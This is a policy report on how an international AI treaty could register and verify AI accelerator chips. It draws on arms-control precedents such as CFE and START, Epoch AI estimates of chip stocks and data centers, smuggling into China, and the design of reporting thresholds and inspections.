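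- **Connection.** The chips are in the same place, or have links between machines faster than 25 gigabits per second in total, or work together on the same tasks.

A group of chips meets the definition if it exceeds either the computing limit or the memory limit. Two standard servers with eight H100s each have exactly 16 chips and fall outside the definition, but a third server in the same building would put all 24 chips on the register. Some smaller groups qualify because of their memory. Nvidia's H200 computes about as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so ten H200s would exceed the memory limit.

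This threshold is more than 6,000 times lower than the one in Biden's executive order, if the order's threshold is read as counting 16-bit operations. Scher and colleagues based it on the training runs they want to ban. Their proposed treaty prohibits runs above $10^{24}$ operations and requires approval for those above $10^{22}$. Sixteen H100s, running at half their peak 8-bit speed, would take about a week to reach $10^{22}$ operations and two years to reach $10^{24}$. At the same speed, 1,000 H100s would reach $10^{24}$ in under 12 days.

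A threshold in the thousands of chips would let a company carry out a run that the draft treaty prohibits without having to declare its chips. Baker and colleagues accept this because they are concerned with much larger projects, which occupy thousands of chips for months. They argue that a lower threshold would intrude on small clusters and even consumer hardware, and would require more precise methods. They suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might also be practical. The two groups disagree mainly about how much computing is dangerous, and they set their thresholds accordingly.

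Any threshold is harder to apply if developers can train one large model across many small data centers, because a state could keep each center below the line. Harack and colleagues assume that such distributed training will work well and conclude that verification has to reach small sites too. Scher and Thiergart give the example of several sites with 5,000 chips each. Baker and colleagues add up everything a single owner controls, wherever it is, which helps only if inspectors know who the owner is. The draft treaty forbids states from splitting clusters to escape the definition.

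Better algorithms cause the same problem more slowly. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, about five chips could do the work of a 16-chip cluster after one year, and fewer than two could do it after two years. They propose banning the research that produces these improvements. Without such a ban, a treaty would have to keep lowering its threshold, or its list would cover a shrinking share of the clusters that mattered. CFE negotiators did not have this problem in 1990, because the capability of a 16.5-tonne tank did not rise that quickly.

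A low threshold is also hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find and that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult. Their treaty requires a register of every covered cluster within 120 days, but their timetable for finding the chips allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100. The timetable makes sense because it starts with the few very large data centers that hold most of the chips. But the first register would probably be incomplete even if every government acted honestly, so a government that received it would have trouble telling an oversight from concealment.

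### What the draft treaty takes from arms control

Apart from its threshold, the draft treaty's register closely resembles New START's database. Both list individual items at named places, but states would update the register every 90 days rather than every six months, as under New START. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents START's exchange of coordinates and site diagrams and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties listed their battleships.

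The draft goes further than New START did in two ways. A state must announce a chip transfer 14 days ahead and wait for approval, whereas Russia and the United States could move a missile between bases without approval. Broken and surplus chips also stay on the register, counted as working chips, until officials certify that they have been destroyed.

States have to give serial numbers only "where available". Baker and colleagues consider a registry of individual chips helpful but not strictly necessary.

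The lists would be shared much less equally than under the CFE Treaty, where all the parties received one another's data. The new technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it received, unfiltered. Other parties would not be guaranteed this access, although their own chips would be on the register. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as reflecting who leads in AI, which is realistic, but it gives smaller states a reason to stay out.

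The challenge inspections, which allow visits to undeclared sites, have a more serious weakness. A country could face up to 20 a year and would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the draft treaty's Executive Council has to approve each one by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, the two states that matter most. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. A host could also refuse under the CFE Treaty, but had to offer assurances in return. Under the draft, the other side could at least learn something from a refusal, and both countries could go on using satellites and spies.

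### How soon a list could exist

States could probably start a list of chips sooner than any other part of an AI agreement. Scher and Thiergart rated a registry of chip ownership and location as highly feasible within a year. It would require people to visit data centers and count the chips, but no new technology. They estimated that chips that could securely report their own location were at least two years away.

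Ownership of AI chips is also easier to disclose than their use, which is why Baker and colleagues separate the two. Declaring use could involve disclosing trained models and the code behind them, which a rival could exploit directly, while a list of data centers and their owners would be less useful to a rival.

A list of chips does not show how their owners use them, and Harack and colleagues stress that satellites and other outside sources reveal little about that either. They judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

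They do see one way an inventory would help in the meantime. The supply of chips is finite, so the more chips inspectors can account for, the fewer remain for a hidden project. This holds only if the estimated total is roughly right, and they acknowledge that secret production would make it inaccurate.

### The US–China talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. They discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). By September, chips that the United States had licensed for sale to China had still not shipped.

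That month, officials from the two countries held their first AI dialogue, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). It took place during trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. A few days later the presidents met in Washington. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that they agreed to continue the dialogue and discuss a way to notify each other of AI incidents. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments". Xi called for AI to remain under human control, and Trump said he intended to leave US regulation of advanced AI unchanged.

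On November 19 the two leaders met again in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining the term. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on exporting advanced AI chips to China.

None of these accounts mentions an exchange of chip inventories, and no published text from the talks provides for one. An incident channel would be useful, but each side would use it to report problems, not to list its chips.

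Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their treaty that starts with a joint declaration on responsible AI by the American and Chinese leaders and limited declarations about chips. In the next stage, the two countries would confidentially tell each other every year about their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of the data centers. The two governments have begun to talk, but they have not publicly completed even the first stage.

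Export controls make the next step, a register with serial numbers, harder. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have already brought large numbers of H100s into China. If China handed over such a register, American officials could compare it with Nvidia's sales records and trace the smuggled chips to their first buyers. This would expose China's supply routes, so China would probably want the controls eased, or an amnesty for chips already in the country, before it agreed.

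## What outsiders can count of the world's AI chips

A government that received a list of another country's accelerators would compare it with what it already knew. Intelligence agencies keep their counts secret, so the best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. It estimates how many AI chips the main manufacturers have sold and which companies own them. Separately, it looks for the data centers that house the chips.

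### Chip stocks from sales figures

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they have sold, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates Nvidia's chip sales from its revenue. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter and gives some indication of how much comes from each chip model. Epoch AI divides each model's estimated revenue by its average price to get the number sold.

For the Hopper generation, mainly the H100 and H200, estimated revenue of $126 billion at about $30,000 a chip comes to 4.2 million chips. At $25,000 a chip, the same revenue would mean 5 million, so the count depends heavily on a price that varies by customer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a check when he said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's full model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips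 and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. That is fairly close for an estimate based on revenue, but Nvidia is also the company that discloses the most.

Epoch AI estimates the number of Google's TPUs from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and an estimate of what Google pays for each chip. It relies mainly on one company disclosure for Amazon's chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the Amazon estimates as the least certain, and most of its 90 percent ranges span about a factor of two. The totals include chips waiting to be installed and chips that owners have retired.

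### The 20.2 million chips and their owners

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, uses Epoch AI's data to put the world's stock at 20.2 million "frontier AI chips", and attributes 1.12 million of them (5.5 percent) to China. These are almost certainly H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. It also reports that Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were roughly a quarter of the total, which again implies a total of about 20 million.

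The choice between counting chips and counting H100-equivalents matters most for weaker chips. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, a model that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules. Together those chips amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but inspectors would have to count all 1.5 million.

The total is also a year old. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were new that year. It also finds that the capacity sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that held for 2026, sales that year would add another 33 million and bring the total above 50 million. American analysts lost count of Soviet tanks in 1990 because the tanks were moving too fast, and a count of AI chips can go out of date just as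 easily.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the company that owned them. The rest were China's 1.12 million and 3.36 million with other owners, some of them known smaller companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the 3.36 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

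The limit is very rough. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category. This had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, as much as the entire stock that Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for.

Ownership also doesn't show where the chips are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies, which may build data centers abroad and rent them to customers in a third country. If an American company put 50,000 chips in Malaysia, they would count as American in this data but belong on Malaysia's list. In October 2026, Epoch AI introduced estimates based on customs records. These estimates give national shares, which are closer to what a state would declare.

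### Finding the data centers

Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or an existing database. Its *Methodology* for data centers gives an example from Mississippi. The New York Times had reported on Amazon data centers in the state, and other information placed some of them in Madison County. Researchers searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that matched those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

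From above, an AI data center differs from a warehouse in its cooling equipment, its rows of backup generators and the electrical substation nearby. Permits add detail. In the United States, for example, diesel generators normally need an air quality permit, and the application often gives their number and capacity.

Cooling equipment also indicates how much power a site uses, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. At one building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 megawatts by standard conversions. Most estimates are less exact, and Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

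The last step goes from power to chips:

$$\text{number of chips} = \frac{\text{power for computing equipment}}{\text{power per chip} \times \text{overhead}}$$

The overhead factor accounts for the rest of the server and the network, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.74 for many chips. A site with 100 megawatts for computing would then hold about 57,000 chips of 1,000 watts each, or 82,000 chips of 700 watts. Satellite images don't show which chip model is inside, so unless the company has disclosed it, Epoch AI infers the model from what the owner was buying at the time.

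The method works outside the United States too, though local permits are often harder to get. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia building by building. In June 2025, colored streaks on a satellite image showed that fans on the first building were spinning, and Epoch AI estimated that the site had 19,000 H100-equivalents. A second building was running by May 2026 and a third by August, which brought the estimate to 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. By comparison, the largest site known to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts.

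Koopmanschap and Barten write that facilities Epoch AI had located held 15 percent of the world's chips, but that figure is out of date. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 percent of the computing power in operation, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the rest is probably not hidden. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and acknowledges that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power. A government with more analysts and better satellites could presumably find many of these sites.

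### The 10-megawatt limit

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers of about 10 megawatts or more, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The chips in a 10-megawatt site fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but they normally need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building that small. In the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A one-megawatt data center can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, so its cooling equipment doesn't distinguish it from them.

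There are also far more small sites to check than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers of all kinds worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts.

The direct evidence for the limit is thin. It comes from a single program for recognizing data centers in satellite images, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The largest site it missed had a capacity of 3.2 megawatts, so the results fit a limit of 4 megawatts as well as one of 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number rests on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. They do not rule out that a government could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end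 would be difficult.

The amount of computing power that fits under the limit depends on the chips. At Colossus 2's ratio, 10 megawatts supports nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents, but at Horinger's it supports fewer than 5,000. Both figures are hundreds of times the 16 H100-equivalents at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a declaration.

### Chinese-made chips

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips and doesn't publish its sales, so Epoch AI compares estimates from others. SemiAnalysis is a chip research firm and Bernstein an investment research firm. For 2025, the estimates of Huawei's two main models were:

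| | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Bloomberg | Not given | About 300,000 | Not given |
| US Commerce Department | Not given | Not given | 200,000 |
| Epoch AI's best estimate | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |

The estimates may disagree partly because the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely in China, while Huawei long used processor parts made in Taiwan and imported memory. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis because its work is the most detailed, and converts the 800,000 chips to about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

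Chips from Cambricon, a smaller company listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, are easier to count. Its annual report lists 117,436 chips sold in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 7,200 of these were small chips for other devices, based on the revenue from those chips and their likely price. That leaves about 110,000 AI accelerators, or about 29,000 H100-equivalents.

ChinaTalk adds up the output of ten Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei and Cambricon, and reaches about 904,000 H100-equivalents. Its unit figures come to some 2.4 million physical chips, so on average each is worth a little over a third of an H100. (Those are the manufacturers' specifications, and ChinaTalk doubts that the chips always live up to them.)

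Forecasts are even more uncertain. The Hudson Institute reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Huawei's output depends heavily on how much high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, it can get. Epoch AI treats this supply as the company's main constraint until about 2028.

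ChinaTalk also estimates the computing power that China has from all sources:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips in other countries, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

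A second ChinaTalk article independently reached nearly the same total, starting from what Chinese AI models need to run. But a Chinese declaration by site would cover only the first three rows, about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The chips used remotely would appear in the declarations of the countries where they are located.

A reader's comment below the article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops (a petaflop is $10^{15}$ operations per second) at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the operations are 16-bit, which is quite close to ChinaTalk's figure, but only 800,000 if they are 8-bit. As with the Vienna troop figures, outsiders can't tell from the total alone what it includes.

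### Smuggled chips

American export filings record quantities and buyers, which should make missing chips easier to notice. But Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that the filings show cumulative shipments, not what is at a site today. Estimates of smuggling therefore rely on court cases, news reports and traces in the market.

The think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. The quantities sellers gave implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable. CNAS combined it with other evidence to produce a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled during 2024. ChinaTalk gives the estimate's 90 percent range as 17,500 to 780,000.

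Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000, so the bottom of the range would be right only if almost all the smuggling had already become public, which seems unlikely.

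ChinaTalk's lower median of 452,000 partly depends on CNAS's figure for 2024, to which ChinaTalk adds a simulated figure for 2025. The simulation draws thousands of random values for each uncertain quantity to produce a range of results. ChinaTalk then adds the lower ends of the two years' ranges together, and likewise the upper ends, which probably makes the combined range too wide.

Trade records can also point to smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $35,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 90,000 chips. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because two customs services can record the same shipment differently.

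All these estimates can change quickly. ChinaTalk's simulation had a median of 240,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 until a new criminal case, the 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, raised it to 312,000. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment alleges that inspectors were shown equipment other than the declared stock.

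## What a declaration of AI accelerators would list

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues describes its chip register in one sentence. Officials filling it in would need much more guidance, including on what counts as one chip and who is responsible for a chip that one company owns and another rents. Arms control negotiators dealt with versions of most of these questions.

### An entry for one site

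Here is an entry for an invented data center with 1,400 racks of 72 accelerators each:

| Field | Invented entry | Closest treaty practice |
|---|---|---|
| Site name and number | Alder Flats, site 0117 | CFE |
| Coordinates | 47°10′20″ N, 101°15′40″ W | CFE, to ten seconds |
| Airport for inspectors | Named international airport | CFE |
| Site diagram | Four halls, a warehouse and a loading dock inside one fence | START |
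| Owner | Company A | Adapted CFE Treaty of 1999 |
| Operator | Company B | CFE, the unit holding the equipment |
| Maker and model | Nvidia GB200, in racks of 72 | CFE and START |
| In service | 1,400 × 72 = 100,800 | New START, deployed |
| Spare | 5,040 | New START, non-deployed |
| In transit to the site | 720 | START |
| Awaiting repair or disposal | 200 | CFE |
| Unique identifiers | A file of 106,760 serial numbers, sorted by rack | New START |
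| Date of the figures | January 1 | All |

Coordinates to ten seconds are precise enough for buildings this large, and the diagram shows where the site ends. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) states that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs inevitably spans several buildings, and describes a network that joins them. An entry should therefore cover the whole campus, with a subtotal for each building. If every building were a separate site, an operator could keep each one below a reporting threshold, or redraw the boundaries as Russia did in 1992.

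A new site would need an entry before its first chips arrived. START required 30 days' notice of a new missile facility, according to the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Notification Protocol*, and notice of a new silo within five days after digging began. Large data centers take far longer than 30 days to build, so this rule would be easy to follow.

The chip model matters because chips change quickly, and a count alone can miss much of the growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. Their combined computing power doubled, because the newer chips were more powerful.

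The parties could agree once on each accelerator model's speed and memory and put the figures in an annex. Anyone who received the lists could then convert them into H100-equivalents. START's negotiators similarly agreed on how many warheads each type of missile would count for. New accelerator models would need their own notification. New START's notification forms, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, include one for the arrival of the first prototype of a new missile type. Nvidia had already begun shipping its next generation of accelerators, Rubin, by late October 2026, according to Epoch AI.

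### What counts as one accelerator

Baker and colleagues use "chip" for the processor, "accelerator" for the circuit board that carries it and "server" for an enclosed unit of several boards. Even "chip" is ambiguous, since some processors consist of several pieces of silicon in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which include the GB200's, have two. The chips in service at the invented site could thus produce four different totals:

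| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Piece of silicon | 201,600 |
| Packaged processor | 100,800 |
| Tray of four processors | 25,200 |
| Rack | 1,400 |

The first count would be the easiest to compare with the output of chip factories, but an inspector can't see inside a sealed package. Trays and racks are much easier to count and also harder to carry off. But an operator could remove some of the processors from a tray without changing the count, and machines from different makers hold different numbers of processors. Scher and colleagues call the whole 72-processor rack a "server", while many companies would use that word for one tray.

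The packaged processor is the best unit to declare, because it is the smallest part that an owner could move to another machine and use. The serial numbers of trays and racks are also worth listing, so that inspectors know which processors should be in which rack. New START similarly had owners copy each missile's number onto its canister.

It also matters who assigns the number. Under START, each country numbered its own missiles "using its own technology" (U.S. Department of State, *START Treaty Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol*). An Nvidia chip in China already has a number from an American company, which has its own record of the sale. Huawei numbers its own chips, so the United States would have no independent record of them.

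### Which models to include

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no sharp line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Their draft covers any hardware that its owner could effectively repurpose for AI. This broad definition leaves fewer gaps, but it could also cover machines for scientific computing or computer graphics. A list of named models would be clearer, but it would go out of date with each new product. The CFE Treaty combined the two methods by defining a tank in general terms and naming the existing types in a protocol. The same combination would suit accelerators if the consultative commission could add models quickly.

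Old chips are a harder case. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2017. The cluster runs a language model with 70 billion parameters. At $60 each, the price in the paper's title, the GPUs would cost less than $8,000. Each has at least 16 gigabytes of memory, so together they exceed the draft treaty's limit of 1,280 gigabytes. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s, which stay just within the limit, at around $500,000.

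If the list left out old models, a state could cheaply build secret clusters from them. Including them would add a very large number of chips with little computing power. START required both sides to keep reporting how many missiles of retired types they had and where, every three or six months depending on the type. For old accelerators, a count by model and site, without serial numbers, would probably be enough.

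### The smallest site

Thresholds in existing proposals range from 16 H100-equivalents to thousands of chips. A low threshold covers small clusters that could work together, but it adds a very large number of locations to the declaration.

The CFE Treaty's thresholds were low. Under the inspection protocol reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a school counted as a military training establishment if it had more than 12 items in any one category. Armies already kept track of every tank, but the owner of 24 accelerators may be a university department without comparable records.

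As a compromise, the declaration could require a full entry for every site above 1,000 H100-equivalents (roughly a megawatt of power) and only regional totals by model for smaller sites. The CFE Treaty's *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* allowed regional totals for the armored troop carriers of internal security forces. A regional total is harder to check than a site entry, but the receiving government could add it to the site entries and compare the sum with estimates of sales.

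Scher and colleagues would instead have states move small clusters into larger, monitored data centers, where the owners could keep using their chips remotely. They compare this to cloud computing, in which customers already use chips in someone else's building. Moving the clusters would make the list much shorter and inspection easier, but it would intrude on owners far more than asking them to fill in a form. Scher and colleagues note that in the United States the government might have to seize private property and pay compensation.

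One option is a staged start, in which states would declare data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days. This would put most of the early effort into the sites that matter most, but it would also give anyone who wanted to hide chips in small sites more time to do so.

### Owners, operators and customers

More than one company can have a claim to the same chips. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data center and Anthropic as its user. The national total would count the chips twice if both companies reported them, and omit them if each left the reporting to the other.

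The operator of the chips should report them, because its staff can open the racks and read the serial numbers. The owner may be a leasing company that has never seen the chips, and a customer may rent them for only an hour. In buildings where customers install their own servers, each customer counts as the operator of its racks, and the landlord should give the government a list of customers so it can check that they have all reported.

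It is less clear whether the declaration should name customers. Cloud companies already know which accelerators each customer uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes billing records that cover accelerator type, hours of use and network layout. But each company's records cover only its own customers, not chips that firms run on their own premises. Short rentals would also make the list out of date within hours. A reasonable rule would be to name only customers that rent most of a site under a long contract, since they may have more control over the chips than the owner does.

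The state would be responsible for the declaration, whichever company filled in the form. It would therefore need a domestic law requiring companies to report, with penalties for those that didn't.

### Chips abroad

The adapted CFE Treaty of 1999, which never took effect, had a useful rule for equipment outside its owner's country. Under the text published by the OSCE, each state would have reported how many of its tanks were in each country, and each host would have reported the tanks on its territory, both its own and other states'. The owner and the host would each have reported tanks stationed abroad.

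A declaration of accelerators could follow the same rule. If an American company had 50,000 chips in Malaysia, Malaysia would list them by site with the owner's name, and the United States would report 50,000 American-owned chips in Malaysia. If Malaysia's figure were 42,000, both governments would have to explain the difference. Reporting by both countries would have helped with the SS-23s that the Soviet Union gave its allies, if those allies had been parties to the INF Treaty. If the country hosting the chips is not a party, the only figure comes from the owner's state.

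Chips that foreign customers use over the internet would stay on the host country's list. Listing them under the customer's country would be misleading, because the host country could switch them off.

### Military and intelligence sites

Governments would be most reluctant to list the accelerators of their armed forces and intelligence agencies. The location and size of these data centers could reveal a secret program or help an enemy choose targets. But exempting them completely would repeat the problem of the Soviet naval divisions in 1990, because a state could take any data center off its list by transferring it to the defense ministry.

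As an intermediate solution, states could declare a single national figure for each model of secret accelerator, like the CFE Treaty's figures for equipment in research and development, and include these chips in the national total. An agreed ceiling would keep the category from growing, as the settlement of June 1991 capped the troop carriers that guarded Soviet missile bases. States could also hand over the site entries as digital fingerprints, using the method described by the National Academies, and reveal individual entries later if a dispute arose.

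This would leave some chips that inspectors could not ordinarily count. It is probably still better than the alternatives, because states would be unlikely to sign a treaty that required full access to intelligence sites.

### Failed chips and new serial numbers

Accelerators break more often than tanks are lost, so a site's serial numbers will keep changing even if its declarations are honest, though how quickly is uncertain. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing center, which physically replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, the invented site would replace about 450 of its 100,800 chips a year, or nine a week.

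Other figures are higher. In the V100 cluster, one of the 128 GPUs, or 0.8 percent, failed in a year. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses data on 18,688 GPUs in the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019. Those GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before failing, which the model treats as a failure rate of about 30 percent a year. At that rate, the invented site would lose some 30,000 chips a year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as reporting hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor, but does not separate accelerators from other parts.

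The low figure is more relevant than Titan's because it comes from recent chips, but it may be too low for a busy site. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same center's Delta machine, found that Delta's H100s were still in early deployment and averaged only about 20 percent use.

Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, or 80 a day, but most of these failures do not require discarding a chip. The count includes software bugs, faulty cables and maintenance. In the V100 cluster, 50 of 58 incidents needed only a restart or similar fix.

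When a technician replaces a failed chip with a spare, the number in service stays at 100,800, but one serial number in the file changes. START required a separate notification, with an explanation, for a missile disabled beyond repair. Accelerator operators could instead report all replacements in the next regular list and show inspectors a current log in the meantime.

The draft treaty would keep counting broken chips, and many of these go back to the manufacturer for repair. The declaration would therefore also have to cover repair centers and manufacturers' warehouses, as the lists exchanged under the CFE Treaty covered army repair units. Otherwise a country could easily remove a working chip from the list by reporting it as sent for repair.

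Spares are a bigger loophole. Cui and colleagues estimate that a larger system like Delta would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to keep running through failures. For the invented site, that would be about 5,000 to 20,000 additional accelerators, all with an innocent explanation. The declaration should count every spare in full, because an operator could connect the spares to one another and use them.

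### A 10 percent rule at a very large site

The CFE Treaty required notice between yearly lists only when a unit's holdings changed by 10 percent or more, so a few tanks could leave a regiment unreported. At a site with 100,800 accelerators in service, the same threshold would be 10,080, and an operator could remove 139 full racks, or 10,008 chips, without reporting it until the next list.

By Nvidia's specifications, each GB200 processor is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so those racks equal about 25,000 H100s. Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, they could reach the draft treaty's prohibited $10^{24}$ operations in about 11 hours. Operators also don't need a threshold this high to avoid reporting routine failures. At a replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, the site would take 22 years to replace 10,080 chips, and swapping in spares would not change the number in service.

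The adapted CFE Treaty required a report within five working days when the equipment present in a country changed by 30 tanks, 30 armored combat vehicles or 10 artillery pieces. An accelerator treaty could require a report when a site's holdings change by 10 percent or by 1,000 H100-equivalents, whichever is less. At the invented site, a change of about six racks would require a report.

The current count should always be compared with the last reported figure. If it were compared with the previous day's count, an operator could remove five racks every day without ever having to report.

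### How often to send a new list

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. Over six months, the interval between START's lists, it therefore grows by a factor of

$$2^{6/9} \approx 1.59$$

If the world's total computing power grows at the same pace, and few chips retire, the share that is missing from the latest list just before the next one depends on the interval:

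| Interval between lists | Growth over the interval | Share added since the last list |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months (CFE) | 2.52 times | 60 percent |
| 6 months (START) | 1.59 times | 37 percent |
| 3 months (the draft treaty) | 1.26 times | 21 percent |
| 1 month | 1.08 times | 7 percent |

START's schedule worked for forces that were mostly shrinking. A list of accelerators that was accurate on its date could be missing more than a third of the computing power by the time the next list arrived. Notifications would fill much of this gap, but until the next full list, a government could not easily tell whether the other side had failed to send a notification or had no changes to report.

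More frequent lists would mean more work, though large operators probably have most of the information already. Avellar and Grunewald would have companies submit documents before an inspection, including an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and shipping and receiving logs. Meta tracks its rate of hardware swaps for both its Nvidia and AMD chips, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). Smaller operators may have less complete records, and ordinary American export rules, unlike the Data Center Validated End User program, don't require inventory logs.

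A quarterly list seems best. The adapted CFE Treaty would have required quarterly totals, due 30 days after the date of the figures. The same deadline would give governments time to correct errors and combine the companies' reports. If lists were monthly, officials would have to start each one just as the previous one fell due.

Notifications would add to the load. Computing power equal to 33 million H100s may reach data centers in 2026. If it all came in batches of 1,000 H100-equivalents, operators would send 33,000 notifications that year, or about 90 a day. Larger deliveries would reduce that number, while transfers and changes at small sites would increase it. New START averaged nearly six notifications a day between two countries, so an accelerator treaty would need software to sort the messages and flag the ones analysts should read.

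## Checking an accelerator declaration and settling mismatches

### Reading serial numbers

Inspectors at Alder Flats, the invented data center with 100,800 accelerators in service, would not have time to read every serial number. They could check a random sample from the list instead. If 1 percent of the listed chips are absent, each pick has a 99 percent chance of landing on a chip that is there. The chance that 300 picks in a row do so is

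$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

So 300 picks would expose at least one gap about 95 percent of the time. To have the same chance of detecting a shortfall of 0.1 percent, or about 100 chips, inspectors would have to read nearly 3,000 numbers.

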